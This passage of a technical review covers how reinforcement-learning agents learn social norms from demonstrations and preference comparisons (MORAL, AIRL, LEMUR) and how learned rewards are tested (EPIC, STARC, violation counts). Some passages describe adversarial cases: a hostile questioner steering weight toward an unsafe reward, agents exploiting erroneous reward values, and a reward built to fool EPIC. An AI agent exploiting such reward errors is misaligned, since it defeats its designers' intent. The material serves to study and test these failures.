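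Peschl and colleagues also compared MORAL with learning from preferences alone in Delivery, for three of the proportions and with 5,000 questions. The preference-only method roughly followed the requested priorities, but its policies were not Pareto-optimal, and for two of the three proportions it didn't learn to avoid vases. The program here preferred trajectories that resembled MORAL's average results, so the preference-only method could at best equal MORAL.

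### Careless and hostile answers

People answer less consistently than programs, so Peschl and colleagues replaced some of the 50 answers in a Delivery run with random ones. When 10% of the answers were random, the policies moved noticeably further from the requested proportions, but adding more noise made relatively little difference. A random answer is right half the time, so 30% random answers means about 15% wrong answers. Even then, MORAL came slightly closer to the requested proportions than it did with perfect answers to randomly chosen questions. When the questions were chosen randomly, asking 50 gave a worse result than asking 25.

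Real mistakes may be harder to handle than this noise. Someone comparing two short clips may consistently overlook a broken vase or favour whichever agent looks busier, and asking more questions would then only increase confidence in the wrong weights.

In another test, Peschl and colleagues left out the delivery reward, kept the helping and cleaning experts, and had the program always choose the trajectory that broke more vases. After 25 such answers, the agent broke fewer vases than at the start.

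Both experts avoided vases, so both learned rewards penalise breaking them. Since the weights can't be negative, every weighted sum of these rewards also penalises breaking them, whatever the answers. The questioner can therefore only choose between two agents that are careful with vases.

As Peschl and colleagues note, this protection requires every reward to lead to safe behaviour on its own. If even one expert were careless, a hostile questioner could shift the weight to the reward learned from that expert. The task reward usually doesn't lead to safe behaviour on its own, and most real projects would include one. In the garden, a questioner who kept preferring shorter walks could move nearly all the weight to the task, and the agent would then cross. A designer can guard against this by setting a minimum weight for the norms, though MORAL as published has none.

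### What a weighted sum cannot express

Maximizing a weighted sum can't produce some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose one policy scores 10 for privacy and 0 for tidiness, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. The third is Pareto-optimal, and many people would choose it as the fairest. But if the weights sum to one, its weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. MORAL will therefore never produce the third policy, whatever answers it receives to its questions. An agent that alternated daily between the first two policies would average 5 on each norm, but it would still ignore the privacy norm every other day.

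Fixed weights also fix the trade-off between rewards. If one piece of litter justifies one step into the garden, it does so whether the owner is away or having a private conversation there. This is a milder form of Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings. Including the owner's presence as context in both the state and the demonstrations lets the learned privacy reward vary with it.

MORAL also requires demonstrations labelled by expert, and running AIRL separately for each expert becomes impractical with thousands of people. Shah and colleagues sorted unlabelled walks by type of walker and found that sorting made little difference to learning the norms everyone shared. When their algorithm treated the two types as one, its F1 score for identifying forbidden tiles, which accounts for both missed and false prohibitions, fell only from 0.907 to 0.891. This suggests pooling the demonstrations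 to learn what everyone avoids and separating them only where people disagree. However, their method covers only absolute prohibitions, and the user must specify the number of types.

In the MORAL experiments, programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers, and all the environments were small grids. Peschl and colleagues also mention that training new policies on the AIRL rewards lowered performance. The questions come from the current policy's behaviour, so the agent can only ask about things it already does, and it may settle on poor weights if it never tries a better alternative.

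### Later methods

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies what comparisons of whole trajectories reveal when the objectives are unknown. It distinguishes this from what it calls the dual problem, where the objectives are known and the comparisons reveal only the user's weights. MORAL's second stage is a case of the dual problem, with AIRL supplying the objectives. Both this paper and *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) keep the weighted sum, so they also miss compromises like the 4 and 4 above.

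In *LEMUR*, the most direct successor, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) drop demonstrations and learn one reward for each teacher from that teacher's comparisons, updating these rewards while the agent trains. They tested the method on a simulated lander, two walking robots and a robot arm, using pairs of teachers with conflicting goals, such as speed and low energy use. MORAL, one of the baselines, improved early on two of the tasks, but on one of the walking robots its scores peaked halfway through training and then fell steadily.

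Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to MORAL's fixed rewards. Demonstrations cover only part of what an agent can do, and as the policy changes it may reach states where the AIRL score is wrongly high. The explanation is plausible, since a fixed reward can't correct an error that the policy has learned to exploit. However, their overall comparison gives LEMUR an advantage, because LEMUR trains six policies and each teacher's score comes from whichever policy suits that teacher best, while MORAL's single policy had to satisfy both teachers.

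LEMUR also takes much more of people's time. It used 3,900 comparisons per teacher by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies on one robot. MORAL needed 25 in total, on much simpler grids. In a small trial of LEMUR with human teachers, two of the researchers made 200 comparisons each in under half an hour, and the resulting policy balanced their two aims. For a norm that people can demonstrate but would struggle to judge from short clips, MORAL's method of learning rewards from demonstrations and weights from comparisons may still be better. Using some of the comparisons to correct the AIRL rewards as well as the weights would be a sensible improvement.

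None of these methods determines whose preferences should count. Peschl and colleagues say that a technical method can't settle which values an agent ought to have, and in MORAL the one person who answers the questions sets the final balance. LEMUR returns a set of policies from which each person can choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one set of weights and one policy for each group of like-minded people. Separate policies work when each group has its own agent and the consequences stay within the group. A robot that walks past everyone's garden can't follow a different policy for each neighbour who is watching, so the neighbours have to agree on the weights, or on who may set them, before anyone answers questions about preferences.

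## Checking what the learned reward encodes

An agent's compliance is weak evidence that its reward contains the norm. The agent may stay out of the garden because the reward penalises trespassing, or because it never learned that the garden is a short cut. Four methods can test whether the reward contains the norm, and they catch different errors: inspecting the reward's values, training a new agent on it, measuring its distance from another reward, and counting violations in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

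### Inspecting the values

Biancacci's 2021/22 Bologna thesis is the most direct attempt to find a norm in a reward learned with AIRL's discriminator. Two agents gather apples on a grid that a wall divides into two private areas, and the norm is that each agent gathers only in its own area. The apples grow in clusters of five, and a picked apple regrows only if others remain nearby. If the agents pick every apple, none regrow and the episode ends.

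Biancacci trained experts under this norm, recorded them, learned a reward from the recordings, and trained a new agent on that reward. The number of apples the new agent took from the wrong area fell to zero, whether or not the experts had left enough apples to regrow.

To check what the learned reward encoded, Biancacci needed data from the forbidden area, which the experts' recordings lacked. Biancacci therefore ran 20 episodes with an agent that had learned to gather without any norm, and calculated the learned reward for each distinct observation and action. Most of the rewards were positive in the permitted area, and all were negative in the forbidden area.

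The difference in reward between the areas matters more than whether the reward is negative, because adding a constant to every reward can change their signs but doesn't change the best policy when episodes have a fixed length. The difference also has more than one possible explanation because of how Biancacci trained the discriminator.

### What f measures against a fixed random policy

In AIRL, the discriminator and the policy train together. Biancacci instead finished training the discriminator against a fixed random policy before training the agent, to measure the agent's progress on the final reward.

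This changes the meaning of the learned score f. As in ordinary AIRL training, the best f is the log-probability of the expert's action plus the log of a ratio of visits. If ρ_E(s) and ρ_U(s) are how often the expert and the random policy visit state s, then

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_U(s) ).

Normally the second term, the log of a density ratio, approaches zero as the distribution of the learner's visits converges to the expert's. A random policy's visits never converge to the expert's, so the term remains and f still partly measures where the expert spends its time.

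Suppose the expert spends 60% of its time around two favourite trees and 2% around a third tree that it is equally free to use, while the random policy spends 20% of its time around the first two and 10% around the third. The second term is then +1.10 at the favourite trees and −1.61 at the third. In the neighbour's area, where the expert never goes, it is as negative as training allows. Something like this probably happened in the thesis, since one of Biancacci's experts left the last tree in its own area untouched for most of the episode. The negative rewards in the forbidden area therefore result from the experts' absence, whatever the reason for it, and a muddy field that the experts avoided would have received them too.

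It is more accurate to say that the thesis used AIRL's discriminator to estimate a density ratio than that it used AIRL. AIRL's recovery results assume that the learner ends up matching the expert exactly, so they do not apply here. The reward network also takes the action as an input, so nothing forces it to separate the reward from the shaping term.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered the same shortcut, describing AIRL with a random policy as a sample-based approximation of maximum entropy IRL. They expected it to work only where a random agent can reach most of the states. Their description fits a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories, for which the correct score does not depend on the policy. When the discriminator classifies single transitions, the correct score still includes the visit term.

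The shortcut does have an advantage for norms, because a random policy keeps violating the norm throughout training and so the discriminator always has examples from the forbidden area. Biancacci's agent learned from scratch on a fixed reward, so the fall in violations shows that the reward can train a new agent, at least in the original environment.

Biancacci also tried the norm-ignorant agent as the discriminator's opponent. The discriminator's loss was higher than with the random policy, which Biancacci took as a sign that the random policy is better for learning the reward. But the loss only measures how easily the discriminator separates the two kinds of behaviour. The norm-ignorant agent gathers apples much as the expert does, so most of what distinguishes them is the norm, and the harder classification may well be more informative.

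### Subtracting a norm-ignorant agent's reward

A reward learned from compliant experts reflects both the norm and the experts' desire for apples. To separate the two, Biancacci learned a second reward from the norm-ignorant agent and subtracted the experts' reward from it. The difference should be small where both kinds of agent want the same thing and large where the norm applies.

Biancacci then used the differences to label moves. The norm-ignorant agent has no information that the norm involves areas, so it cannot label moves by their position. It can only label a move a violation when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. A classifier trained on these labels reached an accuracy of 0.9. A random agent took far fewer forbidden apples when it chose another action each time the classifier predicted a violation.

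The idea is sound in principle. If one reward is the task and the other is the task minus a penalty, subtracting them leaves the penalty. Here, however, each reward also contains a visit term. Assuming that both discriminators trained against the same random policy, its visits cancel, and the difference is

log( ρ_N(s) π_N(a|s) ) − log( ρ_E(s) π_E(a|s) ),

where N is the norm-ignorant agent. This is the log of how many times more often the norm-ignorant agent makes a move than the expert does. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the two agents' recordings would estimate the same quantity without any IRL.

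The accuracy of 0.9 is also weak evidence that the classifier detects violations, because the test labels apparently came from the same threshold as the training labels. If so, the figure measures how well the classifier reproduces that threshold. Biancacci acknowledges that some labels are wrong because many moves in the two areas have similar differences.

The clearest failure concerns walking into the neighbour's area. The norm forbids taking the neighbour's apples but not crossing the wall, and the experts never crossed it. Biancacci explains that they had nothing to gain by crossing, but the training set-up also confined them to their own areas. Harmless crossing therefore looks as forbidden as theft in their demonstrations. Biancacci counted either prediction as correct for such moves and left them out of the evaluation, although only these moves could distinguish "do not take the neighbour's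 apples" from "do not enter the neighbour's area". The thesis therefore shows that the reward contains a rule at least as strict as the norm, but not which rule.

### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Re-optimisation tests whether the learned reward can train a new agent without the policy it was learned with. The reward can fail this test even when AIRL's own policy behaves perfectly, because AIRL training requires less of the discriminator's output than re-optimisation does. During training, the output only has to favour small changes that bring the current policy closer to the expert. By the end, that policy takes a narrow range of actions, and the output outside that range can be almost anything. A new agent begins by acting at random, so it starts where the reward is least reliable.

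A single wrong reward value can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the learned reward in the garden grid is correct except on one tile next to the start, where it is +0.5 instead of −1, and the agent can stand still. With γ = 0.9, stepping onto that tile and staying there forever has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, compared with −3.44 for walking round to the goal. The original policy never lingered on that tile, so its behaviour did not reveal the error.

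Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using the same maze as Fu and colleagues. They trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved, and averaged the agents' scores on the true reward over nine runs.

| Reward | AIRL's own policy | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
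| True reward | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on AIRL's rewards did very badly. They also failed in the original maze, so moving the wall did not cause the failure. These results contradict the earlier experiments, in which state-only AIRL scored −8.82 and −8.07 after the wall moved. The disagreement has no obvious explanation, so a team cannot rely on published transfer scores and has to run the test itself.

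Gleave and Habryka had already reported the problem in 2018. They found that AIRL's reward often overfits to the policy it trained with, and that training a new policy on it fails from most random starting points. Their test task had a car in a valley with a flag on each side, one worth +100 and the other −100. When the good flag was always on the same side, AIRL found near-optimal solutions, although the charts show only the best of five runs. When its side varied between episodes, AIRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations. A conditional norm has the same structure as this second version, because the right action depends on something that varies, such as whether the gate is open.

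Peschl and colleagues also saw performance fall when they re-optimised MORAL's AIRL rewards, and they concluded that the rewards were entangled with the states AIRL's own policy visited.

### Rewards that hold across demonstrators

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, attribute part of the problem to pooling demonstrations from different people. If most neighbours take the top row because they like the view, the discriminator can learn that the top row itself is good. That correlation helps identify the neighbours' behaviour, but it misleads a new agent when the environment changes.

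Their remedy is to keep each demonstrator's data separate. For demonstrator e, the method multiplies the learned score by a number w and calculates how quickly the classification loss L_e changes with w at w = 1. It then adds the penalty

λ ( dL_e/dw )²

to the loss. The penalty is zero when no demonstrator's data would fit better if the score were stronger or weaker. A liking for the view violates this condition, because it explains some neighbours' behaviour much better than others'.

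The experiments used five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations for each. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned the rewards, then randomly changed the masses of the robots' body parts and trained agents from scratch for a million steps. The table gives true scores averaged over five runs. The smoothness penalty is an older remedy that discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output.

| Robot | Expert | AIRL | AIRL with smoothness penalty | AIRL with invariance penalty |
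|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Plain AIRL produced a useless reward for two of the five robots. The invariance penalty helped on all five, though on Hopper and Half-Cheetah the smoothness penalty did about as well. The comparison favors both penalties because Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each robot. They name the method's sensitivity to this setting as its main limitation. They also learned every reward with SAC. In other experiments, rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, so plain AIRL might have done better with PPO.

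The invariance penalty made no significant difference to the learner's performance during adversarial training. Its benefit appeared only when new agents trained on the learned rewards. Someone who measured only how well AIRL's own policy imitates the expert would therefore have seen no reason to use the penalty.

To learn norms, this method would ideally use data from people who have different destinations but all avoid the garden. However, the penalty would leave a habit that everyone shares in the reward as easily as a norm, and it might remove a norm that binds only some of the demonstrators.

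### Telling a bad reward from bad training

When a new agent misbehaves, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Gleave and colleagues point out that re-optimisation alone cannot distinguish the two. A simple check is to calculate the learned reward for both the new agent's behaviour and the demonstrations. If the new agent violates the norm and still earns more learned reward than the demonstrators, the reward is wrong. If it earns less, the optimiser has missed behaviour that earns more reward, and more training or another algorithm may help. It also helps to train an agent on a simple known reward in the same environment, to confirm that the optimiser works there. Several random starting points are essential, and the report should give all the results, not just the best.

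A successful re-optimisation can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state. In the garden grid, A would be the top row, B the muddy bottom row and C the garden, so the error would show only when the top row was blocked.

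### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two reward functions directly avoids training an agent, but subtracting one from the other is not enough, because shaping and rescaling change the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ].

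S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn independently from distributions that the tester chooses. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers R(s,a,s′) and R(s,A,S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. The term with s′ does the same for the arrival state. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

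√( (1 − ρ) / 2 ),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In the earlier three-state example, the true reward is +1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S, with γ = 0.9, and the standardisation treats all states and actions as equally likely. If the learned reward is 0.9 for taking action a at S, −0.9 for taking b there, and zero otherwise, standardising leaves it unchanged.

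| Transition | True reward | True reward, standardised | Learned reward, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A, by action a | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S to B, by action b | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| A to S | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to S | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| S to B, by action a (only after the actions are swapped) | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| S to A, by action b (only after the actions are swapped) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The raw rewards are uncorrelated over the four transitions possible during training, but the standardised rewards are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. The distance is 0.71 if the tester weights all six transitions equally, and 1 over the four transitions possible after the swap. EPIC therefore shows that this reward is attached to actions instead of places only if the coverage distribution includes transitions that could not happen in training.

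In the maze, Gleave and colleagues measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward under three coverage distributions. The distances were 0.06 to 0.10 for rewards learned from preference comparisons, 0.40 to 0.57 for state-only AIRL rewards, and 0.78 to 0.93 for AIRL rewards that depended on the action. An unrelated reward would be closer to the true reward than this last group. The ranking matched how well new agents performed. The preference method had an advantage because its comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward.

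Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, called Mirage, to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when the transitions came from a random policy, and almost zero when they came from an expert. With a mixture of the two, the distance rose to 0.397, because the expert's moves got the agent around the wall and the random moves took it to that spot. New agents trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on AIRL's rewards.

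A missing norm can go undetected in the same way. Suppose a learned reward has the task exactly right but omits a penalty of 3 for trespassing, the standardised task reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is unrelated to the task. If 1% of the test transitions incur the penalty, the distance is only 0.14, even though the norm is missing entirely. If 20% do, the distance is 0.42. A tester who cares about a norm should therefore make violations common in the coverage distribution, or calculate a separate distance for the contexts where the norm applies.

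### Successors to EPIC

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the best policies make, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. The bound is loose. With rewards of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, no two policies can differ by more than 20, but even with the best possible K, a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 16.

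Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, changes the standardisation so that it relies mainly on transitions the environment allows. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which introduced it, reports more accurate predictions than EPIC's, but DARD requires known dynamics that stay similar when the reward is used. With the training dynamics, it would give the learned reward in the three-state example a distance of zero, so the tester has to use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work.

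Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC's guarantee because it depends on the size of the reward instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward can contain large numbers although the choice of policy hardly matters. STARC metrics standardise a reward by replacing it with

E[ R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) ],

where S′ is the actual next state and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as a random one. They then divide by the size of the result and measure the distance between the two rewards. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment, and it bounds the worst possible loss from above and below.

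In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The STARC distance is harder to estimate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero. Their estimates still ranked four rewards in the expected order of distance from the true one, so they are useful for comparing candidates but not for deciding whether a candidate is good enough.

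*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses missing data. On a 10 by 10 grid, EPIC's averages need at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one tile at a time can make fewer than 400. In a small example where shaping should have no effect, the standard deviation of EPIC's standardised reward was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about three quarters missing. The paper's distance, SRRD, adds terms that cancel the shaping using mostly transitions present in the data. Missing data matters most when one of the rewards being compared exists only as a list of scores. AIRL's reward, by contrast, is a network that gives a value for any transition, although its values for impossible transitions may be meaningless.

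All these distances require a second reward for comparison, which is not available for a norm that nobody has written down. A team can test its method on a norm that it can write down and measure the distance there. It can also compare rewards learned from different groups of demonstrators or different random starts. If these rewards are far apart, at least some of them are wrong, but even close ones may share an error about the garden, since none of the compliant demonstrators entered it.

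### Counting violations where violating pays

The most direct test is to put the new agent in situations where it could break the norm and count how often it does. The definition of a violation should not come from the learned reward. The result should be a rate per opportunity, since an agent that never comes near the garden has no chance to trespass. An agent trained on the task alone should violate the norm often in the same test. If it doesn't, the incentive to break the norm is too weak for the test to be informative.

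Gleave and colleagues note that any test of a reward's behaviour predicts only what happens on the transitions it covers. The test contexts should therefore differ from the demonstrations in ways that distinguish the norm from other explanations of the demonstrations. Moving the garden to another tile tests whether the reward penalises gardens or a particular position. Blocking the top row tests whether the agent prefers the mud to trespassing. Li and colleagues ran a test in which every other agent had an extra habit that no norm required. This test can be repeated with AIRL by recording demonstrators who share such a habit and checking whether the new agent drops it when it hinders its task.

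Evaluators can also increase the temptation to trespass in the garden grid step by step, by lengthening the way round. Each length requires a different minimum penalty to deter it.

| Steps in the way round | Smallest penalty that keeps the agent out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 5.13 |
| No way round | 9.00 |

If agents trained on the learned reward take a six-step detour but cut through when the detour is eight steps, the learned penalty for cutting through is between 3.10 and 4.22 times the penalty for each step. The neighbours can then say how long a detour they would expect someone to take, which provides information about the norm's strength that was missing from their own short walks.

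The test also needs cases where the norm does not apply, because a reward that forbids too much will pass any test that counts only violations. For example, if custom allows crossing the garden when the gate is open, the agent should cross it then. Biancacci's reward could be tested by planting some of the agent's own trees where it can reach them only through the neighbour's area. An agent that had learned the norm would walk through without picking anything there, whereas one that had learned never to cross the wall would leave its own apples unpicked. Evaluators should also report task performance, because an agent that does very little has few chances to violate the norm. One of Biancacci's compliant agents gathered from only a single tree.

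Observing no violations is reassuring only if there were many opportunities for one. After 20 independent opportunities without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 independent opportunities, all without a violation.

| Test | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting values | Whether the reward is lower where the norm applies | Why it is lower: places that experts avoided for other reasons look the same |
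| Subtracting a norm-ignorant agent's reward | Where compliant and norm-ignorant agents differ | Harmless behaviour that compliant experts never showed |
| Re-optimisation in the original environment | Whether the reward can train an agent without AIRL's own policy | Errors in options that the best policy doesn't need there |
| Re-optimisation under changed dynamics | Whether the reward survives that particular change | Other changes; whether the reward or the optimiser caused a failure |
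| Reward distance | How closely two rewards agree, without training an agent | Errors on transitions outside the coverage distribution; errors that both rewards share |
| Counting violations | How often the agent breaks the norm, and at what temptation | Contexts nobody thought to test; excessive caution, unless the test includes permitted cases |

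## Using the method on robots, in traffic and on language models

Researchers have applied AIRL and related methods to recordings of people sorting vegetables, ships crossing the Arctic and experts reasoning in writing. They have mostly measured how well the trained agent does its task, or how closely it resembles the expert. None of these studies reports how often an agent trained with AIRL broke a norm outside simulation. In the study that comes closest, a robot arm worked beside people.

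### Sharing a conveyor belt

Two people sorting onions at the same conveyor belt avoid reaching for it at the same time. If one is about to put an onion back, the other waits. Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, tried to teach a robot both to sort onions and to wait in this way. They filmed four pairs of people. Each pair sorted ten batches of ten onions, giving 40 recordings with about 25,000 steps in total. Neural networks converted the video into simple states and actions. A worker's state consists of the locations of the onion and the hand, whether the onion looks blemished, and whether both workers are reaching at once.

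If the far side of the person's onion is hidden, the robot can't tell whether the person will throw the onion away or put it back on the belt. Earlier multi-agent versions of AIRL train policies on the full state of both workers, which the robot can't observe while working. Dec-AIRL gives each worker a policy that uses only what that worker can observe. The critic sees both workers' states, but it is used only in training. The discriminator learns one shared reward, which depends on actions as well as states because Suresh and colleagues considered the assumptions behind a state-only reward too strong.

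In the onion-sorting model, the best Dec-AIRL policy produced 27 clashes, compared with 96 for an earlier multi-agent AIRL and 153 for a version of GAIL designed for human–robot teams. Each count covers 2,304 states, which is also the number of ways to combine the two workers' states (48 × 48) if we ignore the indicator for reaching at the same time. The figures may therefore be the number of situations in which the policies would clash, rather than the number of clashes during normal work.

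Suresh and colleagues ran five sessions with a physical arm, each with ten onions, in which lab members sorted alongside the robot in a fixed way. The human-robot team using Dec-AIRL removed 75% of the blemished onions, compared with 60% for the earlier multi-agent AIRL and 100% for two people. The difference between the two methods is about one onion per session. They reported only the quality of the sorting, not how often the robot and the person reached for the belt together.

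In a second test, run in simulation, a robot arm fed a patient, and any contact other than with the mouth counted as a violation. Dec-AIRL averaged 7 violations per feeding, compared with 12 for the earlier multi-agent AIRL and 4 for the expert that supplied the demonstrations. But Dec-AIRL finished in 35 steps and the earlier method took 131, so Dec-AIRL's violation rate was higher, at about one every 5 steps compared with one every 11. The patient presumably cares more about the total, but Dec-AIRL's lower total seems to come from finishing sooner, not from avoiding contact better. In both tests, the robot used the policy from adversarial training. Nobody trained a new policy on the learned reward, so the results don't show whether the reward contains the norm.

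### Giving way at a door

In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated robot to give way to a person coming through a narrow doorway. They used maximum entropy IRL with a neural network for the reward. They did not need a discriminator because their grid has only 60 by 60 cells and its dynamics are known and deterministic.

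Their reward depends only on the state, but it changes with the situation. Every 0.2 seconds, the network computes a new map of rewards from a picture of the scene, the recent paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The doorway can therefore have a high reward when it is clear and a low one when someone is approaching.

The training data consisted of 15 demonstrations by human operators, which left many cells unvisited. Kathuria and colleagues added artificial demonstrations that started from nearby positions, and penalised differences in reward between neighbouring cells. The penalty fades when the difference is large, so it can smooth the reward without blurring the edge of a forbidden area.

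The researchers tested the robot in 13 new arrangements of start and goal positions within the same scene, with five runs of each. The person never gave way. In ten arrangements, a standard collision-avoidance controller got stuck face to face with the person, so the robot could finish only by yielding. Success in those ten is therefore close to a direct measure of compliance with one norm, yielding. Over all 13, the robot succeeded about 92% of the time, compared with about 82% without smoothing. A hand-written rule that sent the robot back to its starting position after a ten-second stand-off also succeeded about 82% of the time but delayed the person by about 20 seconds.

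Kathuria and colleagues did not measure how close the robot came to the person, or ask anyone whether its behaviour seemed polite. The learned reward made the robot wait, but a separate controller prevented collisions in every version.

### Driving

There are far more recordings of road traffic than of doorways. Suresh and colleagues mention a multi-agent version of AIRL with hidden variables, which its inventors tested on recorded motorway trajectories from the highD dataset and on aircraft trajectories near airports. The hidden variables were meant to reduce the data needed.

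Similarity to real drivers is a poor measure of compliance. If most drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, the most accurate imitation does too, and a score based on similarity will favour it over a car that keeps to the limit. To count violations, an evaluator has to know the limit on each stretch of road.

Motorway data also lacks examples of states that careful drivers never visit, such as the hard shoulder. Kathuria and colleagues describe a maximum entropy method for merging into traffic that sets the reward of unvisited states to zero, so the hard shoulder would have a reward of zero. If the learned reward is negative in the ordinary lanes because every second of travel is penalised, driving on the hard shoulder would earn a higher reward than driving in the lanes.

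### Ships in the Arctic

The most thorough comparison on real data, *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026), uses 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, recorded over nine summers. It divides the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. At each step a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one, and the state describes the ice, the weather, the ship, and the distance and direction to its destination.

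The model they call AIRL differs from the method of Fu and colleagues. Its discriminator omits the policy's probability and the shaping term, and the discriminator's raw output serves as the reward. They tested the original design separately, under the name "canonical AIRL", with a state-only reward. They also tested maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward, and PEMIRL, which infers hidden variables for each ship and lets the reward depend on them.

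The table shows two measures. The first is the typical probability (geometric mean) that the trained model gave to the ship's actual next move. For the second, the researchers trained a new agent on each learned reward and counted how often it reached the destination on held-out voyages.

| Method | Probability of the actual move | New agent reaches destination |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | 8.9% |
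| Maximum entropy IRL, linear reward | 17% | 17.5% |
| PEMIRL | 20% | 59.2% |
| AIRL without its usual structure | 23% | 59.1% |
| Canonical AIRL, state-only reward | 24% | 80.9% |
| GAIL | 25% | 61.7% |
| Sequence model trained to predict moves | 44% | No reward to train on |

Canonical AIRL's reward was the best for training new agents, which is encouraging evidence for the structured discriminator on real data. But the new agents sailed in the same waters under the same dynamics, so the experiment tested re-optimisation rather than transfer to a changed environment. The state also includes the distance to the destination, so a reward for getting closer could score well even if it did not depend on ice.

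GAIL's result is surprising because its discriminator should become uninformative once the learner matches the expert. A likely explanation is that the learner never matched the expert. PEMIRL's own policy, trained alongside the reward, reached only 4.2% of destinations, far fewer than a new agent trained on the same reward. Gleave and colleagues found the reverse in their maze experiments, where AIRL's own policies did well and new agents failed.

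The ranking changes again for whole routes. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues calculated complete routes from the learned rewards, and those from PEMIRL and the unstructured AIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. Routes from the linear reward stayed in the right corridor but never reached the destination, and agents trained on that reward learned to loiter in high-reward areas.

None of these measures concerns a norm, such as keeping clear of a protected area. The model also leaves out speed, so its reward could not contain a norm about slowing down. Ships differed considerably in their behaviour, yet giving each ship its own hidden variables made predictions worse. Most of the differences arose because the ships sailed different routes in different ice. When the researchers compared ships on the same routes, the ratio of variation between ships to variation within each ship's voyages fell from 1.03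 to 0.23. Demonstrators who seem to follow different norms may likewise just be acting in different circumstances.

### Classrooms and hospitals

Researchers can simulate the sea, but they have no good simulator of a student or a patient. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, points out that AIRL and GAIL are therefore unsuitable in classrooms and clinics, where the algorithm would have to experiment on people. The dissertation builds on energy-based distribution matching, which uses only recordings of the expert to fit a policy and a model of the states the expert visits. In its basic form, the method returns a policy but no reward.

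A trial with 104 students compared ways of choosing the next exercise in a probability course. Students chose whether to solve a problem alone, study a worked example or work with the tutoring program, and a trained policy could override them. One policy, learned from the choices of 244 earlier students, overrode 28.2% of decisions. Another, trained by offline reinforcement learning on data from 2,716 students with learning gains as the reward, overrode 66.7%. Students under the first policy did better on the final test after adjustment for their initial scores (one-sided p = 0.048), but the other measures of learning showed no significant difference between the two groups.

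A policy trained on students' choices will tend to agree with students, which explains the low override rate better than respect for their autonomy does. The designers had built the norm of respecting autonomy into the system themselves by letting students choose first.

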